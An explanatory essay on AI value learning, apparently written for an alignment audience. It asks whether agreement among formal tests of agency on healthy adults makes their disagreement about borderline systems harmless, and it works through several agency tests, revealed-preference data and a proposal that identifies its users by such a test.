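# Does Agreement on Healthy Adults Make Disagreement Between Tests of Agency Harmless for Value Learning?

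## Value learning, tests of agency, and the claim that adults are enough

Value learning is the project of building an AI that infers what people want and acts on that inference. It is appealing because writing human values down as instructions works badly. A cleaning robot ordered to clear away all mess will also clear away a half-finished jigsaw, and adding a rule about jigsaws won't protect the bank statements that someone was sorting on the floor. A value learner instead works from what people choose, what they say, and what they go back and undo. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and searches for the reward that would explain it. A reward is a number that scores each outcome, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

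The builder of a value-learning system has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from. A robot in a family house lives with two parents, a baby, a dog and a thermostat. Inverse reinforcement learning will return a reward for any of them, including the thermostat, which behaves much as if it wanted the living room at 20 degrees. The technique assumes that whatever it observes has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that earlier work on inferring people's intentions from their actions leaves open whether to treat a system as an agent in the first place.

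An agency test is a formal rule for deciding whether, or to what degree, a physical system is an agent. Researchers in AI, causal modelling and economics have produced several, and the tests disagree about many systems. A borderline case is a system that some tests classify as an agent and others do not. The harmlessness claim is that disagreement about other systems does no damage to value learning, because the tests agree on healthy adults, and healthy adults are the people whose values an AI should learn.

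### Verdict, boundary and goal

A value learner needs a verdict (is this thing an agent?), a boundary (where does the agent begin and end?) and a goal (what does it want?). A mistake about one can cause a mistake about another. Suppose a toddler picks up its mother's tablet and orders nine boxes of the same cereal. A learner that credits the order to the mother is right that she is an agent, but it gets the boundary wrong by treating the toddler's fingers as hers. As a result, it misjudges how much she likes the cereal.

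An agent's boundary need not be its skin, either. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, allows for agents that sense, think and act across space, time and several substrates, with no small local body. A firm with offices in six countries would fit this description.

Agency also differs from sentience, the capacity to feel, and a being will often have one without the other. A program that plays go to win is a decent candidate for agency, but few people suppose that losing hurts it. A surgical patient occasionally wakes while a muscle relaxant still prevents all movement. The patient may feel the knife but cannot react, so a test based on outputs has nothing to measure. A low score for agency is therefore no evidence that a being cannot suffer, and it doesn't remove whatever reasons people have for caring about that being. Value learning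 depends on agency because it needs goals to learn, while much of the moral interest in babies and dogs depends on their sentience.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain the same system in different ways. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what the system will do from its mechanism, while someone taking the intentional stance predicts it by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newton's equations explain a falling stone more simply than a desire to reach the ground does, because we would also have to explain why the stone wants to get there along a parabola.

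Their test makes this comparison numerically. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and first calculates how well "devices" predict the outputs. A device is any rule that predicts the next output from past inputs and outputs. Each rule assigns a probability to the observed sequence. The observer averages these probabilities over all the rules under consideration, using weights chosen in advance, to get M_d.

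Then the observer does the same for agents. An agent has a goal, and for any goal one can compute which actions would serve it best at each step. Real agents slip, so the model has the agent take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over the possible goals and error rates gives M_g. If the observer starts with even odds between agent and device, Bayes' rule yields:

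P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The same calculation ranks the goals, so it says something about what the system wants as well as whether it wants anything.

The paper tests this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter steers a triangle. A device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different rule tables. An agent wants one of the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds still favoured an agent by roughly 98,000 to one. A hundred random moves fitted neither explanation well,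 and the probability of agency was 8%.

In one trajectory, the triangle seems to head for one balloon, then changes course and heads for another. The agent explanation is far more probable than the device explanation if the observer's set of possible agents includes some that occasionally change their goals, but far less probable if it includes only agents that stick to one goal. Two observers can therefore apply the same formula to the same movements and reach opposite verdicts because they began with different assumptions about agents. Orseau and colleagues accept this; they call the probability subjective and intend it to reflect the observer's background knowledge. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects the test to the same feature of Dennett's view, on which there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and adds that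 the method has been tested only in small gridworlds.

On this approach, the thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short descriptions. The mechanical description of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is an enormous list of numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at go", takes one line. The approach therefore strongly favors describing the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current board.

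### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the agent-or-device comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it may class an accidentally perfect object as an agent. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which could hardly be better at reducing the flow of water. They also point out that a single two-way choice provides too little behaviour for a goal to compress. They instead define an agent as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

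Their worked example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two probabilities of getting the cheese swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese starts choosing left.

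To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They pair each ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others still, and record which of the others respond. Moving the cheese changes the decision rule, so an arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule.
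2. Check whether the response survives when the variable behind it no longer affects anything further on. The mouse's response to the cheese survives. Its response to the slipperiness of the ice does not: once position has no bearing on cheese, the mouse has no reason to care where it ends up. Cheese matters for its own sake, and position only as a means.
3. Check whether the response disappears when the choice itself no longer affects anything. If moving left or right makes no difference to the world, a mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese stops adjusting.

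A variable whose mechanism responds in this way is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a utility, meaning something the agent wants. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true set of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation it could face, which is a strong assumption for a mouse. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report some that do not exist.

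An installed thermostat fails the test because, if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass, since designers who knew about the rewiring would have built something else. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems the same way: the process that trains a policy by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, but the finished policy, once its weights no longer change, generally does not. AlphaGo's policy network therefore probably does not count as an agent under this test, although the comparison of descriptions clearly classed it as one. The result depends on whether the system being tested includes whatever made it.

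*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a general objection to *Discovering Agents*, that its definition leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the model contains an agent only when they are included. The same paper calls the algorithm theoretical, not something one could apply in practice. A forum summary by the research team, also called *Discovering Agents*, acknowledges part of this, saying that whether a variable is a decision or a utility is relative to the overall choice of variables. A commenter there argued that agency is more of a gradient than a yes-or-no property, and that "consequentialist" would have been a better name for what the procedure picks out.

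### Choices that fit together

Economists had a test called revealed-preference consistency long before either of these, though they did not build it to find agents. It checks whether a set of choices could have come from maximising a single utility function, a scale that ranks everything the chooser could have had.

A shopper buys apples and pears on two trips. On the first trip, apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. Four apples and 2 pears would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, leaving money for extra fruit, so the choice reveals a preference for (2 apples, 4 pears) over (4 apples, 2 pears). On the second trip, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears for 10, when 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost 8. This choice reveals the opposite preference. No utility function on which more fruit is better can rank each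 basket above the other.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure how inconsistent a shopper's choices are, which distinguishes this shopper from one whose purchases make no sense at all. For a given fraction e between 0 and 1, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. When e = 1, the two trips contradict each other. As e falls, the contradiction remains as long as the rejected basket, which costs 8, is cheaper than e × 10. It disappears at e = 0.8, where each basket costs exactly as much as the other's reduced budget and the shopper could be indifferent between them, so the index is 0.8. Loosely, the shopper behaves like someone with consistent preferences who wastes up to a fifth of the budget.

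The score means little without the prices used to produce it. A random-number generator that spends its whole allowance at prices that never change scores a perfect 1, because no two of its purchases can be inconsistent. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues' test classified random movement on a grid as probably a device. Even consistent purchases usually fit a great many different utility functions, so a pass does not identify the goal.

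The receipts also don't show who was shopping. It might have been a couple who take turns, or one person before and after giving up sugar. The other tests have the same gap. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", and Kenton and colleagues need somebody to choose the variables. In each case, the person who runs the test mostly sets the boundary.

### Why the disagreement might not matter

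In February 2026 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, posted *We are confused about agency* on the forum LessWrong. The title is a saying among people who work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents as a route to AI safety, and they tend to use it as a reason to delay AI until more of the mathematics is in place. Wyeth is uneasy with the saying and gives about a 65% chance that "confused" is simply the wrong description. The post compares agency to biological life, which takes many forms and works through many mechanisms but shares common principles such as evolution. This comparison helps the claim that disagreement between tests of agency is harmless, because biologists study horses without first settling whether a virus is alive.

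One participant in the discussion under the post went further and called agents an "empirical cluster", a group of things that share properties such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets. The cluster has edge cases, like every other category, and the participant did not expect a very precise definition to be possible, or necessary for AI safety. Somebody replied with about twenty systems to classify. The answer was a plain yes for a human, a dog, a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon, the company, and no for evolution by natural selection. A thermostat was either a very weak agent or not one at all, and it was only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent.

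Nobody in the thread lays out the harmlessness claim step by step, and Wyeth's post is about a slogan, not about whose values to learn. But the pieces are there, and with the step about adults made explicit the argument runs:

1. Agents are an empirical cluster, with clear members and some edge cases.
2. Healthy adult humans are clear members, and every serious agency test counts them as agents.
3. The values that an AI should learn are the values of healthy adult humans.
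4. A verdict on some other system makes no difference to what the AI learns about those adults' values.
5. So disagreement between agency tests does not damage value learning, which can go ahead without a precise definition of an agent.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear. Kenton and colleagues, whose test is strict enough to exclude a thermostat, say that it reliably classifies humans as agents, because people usually change what they do when they learn that their actions will have different effects, and they can be told this directly. A commenter in the thread maintained that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings exists in the observer's description, not in the world. Another answered that far more information flows within each of two brains than between them when their owners trade comments, and that any sufficiently detailed description must include this difference.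 If the second commenter is right, the boundary around an adult human is fairly easy to draw.

One critic objected that the dominant theory of agency, expected utility maximisation, contains anomalies that point to a better, undiscovered theory. Wyeth answered that there need not be an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Neither of them discussed how the objection bears on premise 2. All three tests described above rely on the idea of optimising some objective. If that idea is flawed, their agreement about adults is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated methods would be.

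The most telling exchange was about rigour. A commenter granted that people have strong intuitions about agents, but warned that giving up on making them precise would lose a lot for AI safety. The participant who had spoken of an empirical cluster replied that this is true only for safety plans that rely on a precise definition, and conceded that some plans, "like direct cosmopolitan value alignment", probably would. That participant mostly dislikes such plans. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, an essay on the same forum, describes a cosmopolitan agent as one that satisfies the desires of all the things that ought to have some steering power, including things it will never meet and things it dislikes. An AI of that sort has to know which things those are before it starts. Each decision about a borderline case then changes whose desires the AI must satisfy, so premise 3 fails.

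### Leaving it to the adults

So it matters a good deal whether learning adults' values is enough. The main argument that it is, the delegation reply, is that only adults' values need to be learned because adults already care about infants, animals and others. If the parents in a house want the baby fed and the dog walked, a robot that has learned what they want will see to both without having to decide whether the baby or the dog is an agent. Someone who hopes for a thoroughly cosmopolitan outcome could still prefer this approach, since it leaves hard cases to people who have some practice at them rather than to a formula.

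The drawback of this reply is that everybody outside the group of adults gets only as much weight as the adults give them. If the parents cannot stand the dog, the dog has no separate claim on the robot. The reply also doesn't fully settle what the robot should do when parents want the baby to have what the baby wants, within reason, as they often do. The robot can learn that wish from the parents, but to carry it out, it has to find out what the baby wants, which it can only partly learn by watching the parents.

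The same choice comes up in more ambitious schemes. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more and thought better, act where those wishes converge, and hold back where they diverge. The beings whose wishes are included are called the extrapolation base. If the base is adult humans, infants and animals depend on what those adults would want for them if they knew more and thought better, which is the delegation reply with wiser adults. Any wider base requires a rule for deciding which other beings to include.

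## Healthy adults: what the tests agree on and what they leave open

The harmlessness argument leaves the hard cases to adults, which works only if adults are clearly agents. Its second premise is that every serious agency test counts healthy adults as agents. Of the three tests, only revealed-preference consistency has been used much on real people.

Orseau and colleagues' test has run only in gridworlds, although the person who steered the triangle has in a sense already taken it. The test classified the triangle as a device whenever it moved in circles, but nobody would conclude that the person had stopped being an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that people would pass the causal test, and they are surely right about most people. But running it would mean changing one feature of a person's world, holding the rest fixed and waiting for them to adapt, which is harder to arrange for someone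 pursuing a career than for a mouse looking for cheese.

### How adults score on consistency

Economists have tested the choices of thousands of adults. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adult members of a Dutch survey panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a position on a line on a computer screen. The slope of the line varied, so gaining a blue point sometimes meant giving up many red points and sometimes very few. Only one account would count, and each was equally likely. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid one euro for every four points in the account that counted.

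The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, which loosely means that people wasted up to 12% of their budgets through inconsistency. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in the choices of 269 people (22.8%), and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested for calling somebody a utility maximiser. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. So most adults did far better than chance, but a tenth scored 0.676 or lower, close to the random average. The panel represents Dutch-speaking households, not healthy people in particular, so illness may explain a few of the low scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Choi and colleagues mention more ordinary causes, such as slips of the mouse, arithmetic errors and rules of thumb that people adopt to get through a tiring task.

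A high score doesn't guarantee good sense, either. Someone who always puts every point into the blue account scores a perfect 1, even though blue is often more expensive and no more likely to pay out. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and scored the originals and mirror images together. This doesn't lower the score of someone who treats two equally likely accounts alike. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

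Expected utility is an even stricter standard, because it also specifies how a person should weigh uncertain outcomes. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with three accounts, in which 154 people knew the odds for one account but not how the remaining probability was split between the other two. Each person made 50 choices, according to *GARP-EFM* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses the same data. Only 20 of the 154 chose in a way that fits any utility function perfectly, and none fitted expected utility with the three accounts treated as equally likely. This also matters for the causal test, because Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes agents that maximise expected utility, and strictly speaking these adults did not.

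The most difficult result for premise 2 comes from comparing the same people in two settings. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) invited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China to make 22 choices much like the Dutch ones, and compared these with two years of records of their meat and vegetable purchases. Average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero. Chen and colleagues then shuffled each person's spending shares among that person's own budgets 10,000 times. The real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket.

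The same adults are presumably just as much agents when they buy groceries as when they take part in an experiment. Their grocery choices seem to be noisier, and they shift with the season, the time of day and what is on offer. A month's meat purchases also tend to feed a household, whose members may want different things.

A defender of the harmlessness claim can say that if healthy adults fail a test of agency, the test is wrong. That seems right, but it changes how much the agreement shows. If people reject or excuse any test that healthy adults fail, the remaining tests will agree about healthy adults whether or not they detect anything that adults have in common.

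### Tea, coffee and a minus sign

Even if every test classifies a particular adult as an agent, a value learner still has to learn her goal. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that even perfectly consistent choices do not determine it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adds that a utility function rebuilt from such choices is only ordinal, so it ranks the options but does not measure how strongly she prefers one to another. This is a problem for a household robot that has to weigh a small benefit to one parent against a large harm to the other.

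All of this assumes that people choose what they prefer. People make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and ask what can be learned from behaviour without it. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and has to infer both p and R from it.

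A woman in a café can have tea or coffee, and she orders tea. At least three readings fit:

| What she wants | Tea | Coffee | How she chooses | Her order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tea (R) | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest-scoring drink | Tea |
| Not tea (−R) | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest-scoring drink | Tea |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the scores | Tea |

The second reading is absurd, but it fits her behaviour exactly as well as the first. Adding hot chocolate to the menu won't help, because whatever scores highest on R scores lowest on −R. The trick works for any planner, however muddled. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

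(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the two readings predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy from the start, so there is nothing left to learn by watching for longer.

A preference for the simplest explanation probably won't pick out the reading that most people would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Turning the first reading into the second takes only two minus signs, and they prove that the two are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. The third is among the simplest readings available. A reading that most people would accept has to describe which mistakes people make and how large they are, which adds to its length. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social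 security number, can change what someone will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use arguments like this one to support their conjecture that the sensible reading is more complicated than the empty ones, but they don't prove it.

A robot acting on the first reading would bring her tea, but on the second it would try to help her by keeping tea away from her for the rest of her life.

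She can pass the agency tests on either reading. In the causal test, a mouse that hated cheese and fled from it would produce the same arrow as a mouse that loved it. In Orseau and colleagues' test, the hypothesis that an agent wants coffee but errs nine times in ten predicts a cup of tea exactly as well as the hypothesis that it wants tea and errs one time in ten. An observer will favor the second hypothesis only if they gave more weight to low error rates beforehand.

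### What would rule out the backwards reading

Nobody, including Armstrong and Mindermann, believes that the tea drinker hates tea. People regularly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want to find a minimal set to build into an AI. For example, assuming that people mostly do what gets them what they want would be enough to conclude that the tea drinker likes tea.

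Agreement between the tests that healthy adults are agents wouldn't settle what those adults value. A man who looks at his phone at two every morning and complains about it at breakfast may enjoy the phone and complain because everyone does, or he may want to sleep and be unable to stop himself. Both are ordinary human psychology, but an AI trying to help him should leave the phone alone in the first case and lock it in a drawer in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people disagree about how to interpret behaviour. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. It therefore matters who writes the assumptions an AI uses to infer values from behaviour.

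One way to improve them is to put more psychology into the model. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications, and researchers have tried both adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using more than behaviour. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some values from others. If the man with the phone wants to be patient with his children and knows he is patient only when he has slept, the AI has reason to think he wants to sleep. This looks promising for adults, who can explain how their values are connected, although it relies on those values being coherent.

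*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact recent result. Its method learns from several imperfect people and needs a stated bound on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the rewards on which everyone stays within their bound. In the café, ordering tea is the woman's best choice under R but falls one point short of the best under −R, so a bound of 0.2 rules out the backwards reading. Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can only narrow the set of rewards. They also prove that the method can come close to the rewards an ideal demonstrator would reveal, even if none of the real ones is nearly ideal, provided that their behaviour covers a wide enough range and the bounds are tight in the right places.

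But the method assumes this bound, which is a claim about how good people are at getting what they want. No bound excludes a reward that scores everything equally, since all behaviour is optimal under it, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules to avoid such trivial answers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work on the problem in economics and machine learning. Among the basic difficulties the two fields share, they still list that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

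### Where an adult begins and ends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the boundary between an adult and their surroundings is a matter of choice, as is everything else about agency. It starts from a common definition, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. To apply this definition, the paper argues, an observer must first draw the boundary, choose which variables could count as causes, decide which goals are meaningful (otherwise a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill), and decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls a set of these choices a reference frame, and a system may be an agent in one frame and not in another.

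One example of a boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick can use it to feel the way or to push things, so it is reasonable to count the stick as part of the person. A phone is a harder case. Suppose a woman goes swimming every Tuesday because her phone reminds her. If the phone counts as part of her, she wants to swim and reliably does. If it doesn't, she swims when a device prompts her, and a value learner might doubt that she cares about swimming at all. The same problem arises with a notebook in which someone writes down what to do next. But a boundary that includes the phone also includes the shopping app that influences what she buys, and perhaps the value learner itself, if it runs on the phone.

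Drawing the agent's boundary further inwards also causes problems. If the agent is only the brain, hunger is an outside influence, like an advertisement, and an AI that switched it off would be removing a distraction, whereas if the agent is the whole body, the AI would be tampering with what the person wants.

Time raises the same problem. The shopper with the apples and pears scored 0.8 over two trips, but either trip alone scores a perfect 1, since one purchase cannot contradict itself. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that if something the experimenter can't see, such as the passage of time, alters a person's preferences, then choices that made sense when the person made them may fail the test together. Whoever runs the test has to decide how long a stretch of life to treat as one agent, and this becomes difficult when earlier and later selves want opposite things.

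Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and say that a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof are still needed. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but speed limits can be enforced because everyone measures from the road. For most purposes, the living human body can serve as a shared frame for agency. It predicts behaviour well, and Abel and colleagues consider usefulness for prediction as one rule for choosing frames. The convention weakens where an AI can act on things near the agent's boundary, such as a person's phone, hunger or preferences next year.

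### How finely to describe a goal

Choosing a frame includes choosing how much detail to put into a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what it means to say that the mouse wants the cheese. It might want that particular piece or any piece, to eat it now or to have it for later, or merely to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

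An adult couple who order the same curry every Friday may want curry, that restaurant's curry, an evening without cooking, or half an hour to talk while they wait for the food. A robot that learns "curry" and starts making an excellent one at home would satisfy the first want but might take away the time to talk. The robot can find out some of what they want by seeing them order pizza when the restaurant closes for a fortnight, or by asking them, which isn't possible with a mouse. But each answer settles only one of an endless number of conditions.

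Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a grid that contains no cheese. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* then gives the mouse a score of zero whatever it does, but the mouse may still want cheese. Adults have plenty of goals that their choices may never reveal, such as a ninth-floor tenant's longing for a garden.

There could still be a fact about what the couple want, though perhaps a vague one, as most facts about people are. Charlie Steiner makes a more radical argument.

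### The thermostat and the Doritos

*Humans aren't agents*, a LessWrong post by Steiner, begins with a thermostat that seems to want the whole house at a set temperature. If someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat doesn't try to unblock them and carries on as if it cared only about the ground floor. We can revise the description to fit this case and each one after it, but every revision makes the thermostat sound less like an agent. Eventually we describe it as something that raises its output when one voltage drops below another, and saying that it wants anything adds nothing to that description.

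Steiner thinks the best description of a person depends on the range of environments considered. In the environment of our distant ancestors, Steiner would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If the environment also includes Doritos, the better description is someone who wants tasty food. If it includes heroin, predicting Steiner's behavior requires a description of anatomy and chemistry. The person looks less like an agent as the range of environments widens, and Steiner sees no level of description that reveals the person's true values. So the instruction "assume humans are agents and infer their values" doesn't pick out one set of values. An AI would have to learn a certain way of describing people, and might have to learn from people how they do it.

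Several commenters defended the concept of wanting. One pointed out that it helps us predict behavior: you can expect Garry Kasparov to beat a random opponent at chess without being able to guess a single move, because you know what he is trying to do. The same commenter argued that anyone who wants something from an AI is already an agent with respect to that thing. Another objected that the comparison with a thermostat ignores people's ability to examine their own desires. This objection seems the strongest, since an adult can turn down heroin because of what it would make them want, and a thermostat can do nothing comparable. Steiner mostly agreed, but answered that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the universe.

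By the end of the exchange, one defender had accepted that nobody can determine a single true want from a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy. But the defender did not think that fallible ideas of what people want are necessarily fatal. The right comparison is with what happens anyway, when people act on the same fallible ideas without help from AI.

That is the best reply available to defenders of the harmlessness claim, and some evidence supports it. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Nobody had to decide whether a preference for flat roads reflected the driver's values or the condition of the driver's knees. A defender can add that these troubles don't come from the disagreement between agency tests, since the tea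 drinker's minus sign would remain even if there were only one test and everybody accepted it. So the harmlessness claim is, strictly speaking, still tenable, but agreement on the verdict gives a value learner much less than the claim's second premise seems to imply.

How much the open questions matter depends on what the AI will do with the values it learns. A route planner chooses among roads that people already drive on, where most plausible interpretations of what they want lead to the same route. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a larger aim, which is to learn a utility function that an AI could optimise more capably than people can, making the world better for them than they could themselves. Such an AI would look for outcomes far from any that adults have chosen between, and there the interpretations differ. For example, a ripe peach satisfies both "wants tasty food" and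 "wants to eat well", but a tastier Dorito, which such an AI could invent, would satisfy only the first.

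## A proposal that finds its user by a test of agency

If an AI pursued a learned utility function more capably than people can, it would need to have learned that function from the right people. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a design, first called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), that uses a test of agency to help find them. The AI works out which agents could have prevented it from existing, decides which of them are human, and acts on what those humans want. It takes no instructions or ratings from anyone, so it has no feedback channel to tamper with. But a mistake about which things are agents could change whose values it follows.

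### From programs to agents

The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and gives more weight to simple ones. Each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. To find out whether a universe is running a program, the AI asks whether the physical world would be different if the program gave a different output. Suppose a robot turns left if a number is prime and right if it isn't. If the program that checks for primes gave a different answer, the robot would end up in a different place, so this universe is running that program. Kosoy and Appel supply the mathematics for this step in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The design also treats people as programs, which take in sights and sounds and put out movements.

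Next, the AI has to decide which of the running programs are agents. Write G for a program and U for a utility function that it might be pursuing. Kosoy measures how well G pursues U by

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy scores at least as well on U as G's own policy]

The value of g is 1 if half of all random policies do at least as well as G, and about 10 if one in a thousand does.

Anything can look skilful if U is tailored to it. A parked car, for example, scores perfectly if U rewards only staying put. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest description of U, from g. The highest value of g − K(U) across all U measures how much of an agent G is, and the U that achieves it is the best guess at what G wants.

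Suppose a woman grows tomatoes on her balcony, and the AI considers two explanations of what she does there:

| What she might want | g | K(U) | g − K(U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To keep the tomatoes alive | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| To make one exact series of movements | 300 | 295 | 5 |

About one random policy in a million would keep the tomatoes as healthy as she does. Practically none would reproduce her movements, so the second explanation fits her far more closely, but it takes 295 bits to write down. Each extra bit of score doubles the odds, so the AI favours the tomato explanation by 2^(8 − 5), or 8 to 1. A real goal would need many more than 12 bits, but the comparison would work the same way.

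A commenter on a summary of the proposal pointed out that the second kind of explanation might still be favoured. Let U be 1 for behaving exactly as this woman's brain would and 0 for anything else. If random policies make every two-way choice by tossing a coin, only one in 2^n will match her through n choices, so g = n. The description of her brain is enormous, but it doesn't get longer as n grows. The tomato explanation gains more slowly, because some of her choices, such as which hand holds the watering can, make no difference to the tomatoes. After enough choices, copying her brain would become the favoured goal, and an AI that adopted it could do nothing for her except behave as she already does.

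Kosoy and Appel suggest solving this by drawing the random policies in a way that favours simple ones, just as K(U) favours simple goals. A policy that takes B bits to describe is then drawn with a probability of roughly 2^−B. For the goal of copying her brain, g and K(U) are now both about B, so the score stays near zero however long anyone watches her. The tomato explanation scores higher if it is much shorter than a full description of the behaviour it explains.

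This measure also rules out the interpretation that the tea drinker hates tea. Every possible policy avoids tea at least as well as hers does, so g would be zero. Using this measure amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

Changing the programming language can change description lengths by up to a fixed number of bits. This makes little difference if the best explanation of a person's behaviour leads by thousands of bits, but it could easily reverse a lead of three. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) says that there is no standard way to give a rock a utility function, and that stable answers should be expected only for systems that are agents to a high degree, though even this is unproven. A first conjecture, that the behaviour of an ideal agent almost determines its utility function, is false as stated, though other versions may hold. So in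 a borderline case, an arbitrary choice of language may affect both whether the system counts as an agent and what goal it is assigned.

### Who could have stopped the AI

A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The engineer who wrote the code and the director who approved the budget are both precursors. Kosoy mentions that the definition might include every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

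The definition gives no usable answer when a hypothesis states as a fixed fact that the engineer built the AI, because supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests fixing this by also making the supposition under slightly vaguer hypotheses that leave open whether she built it. Agents that exist only because of something the AI did cannot be precursors, which prevents the AI from creating an easily satisfied creature and making it the user.

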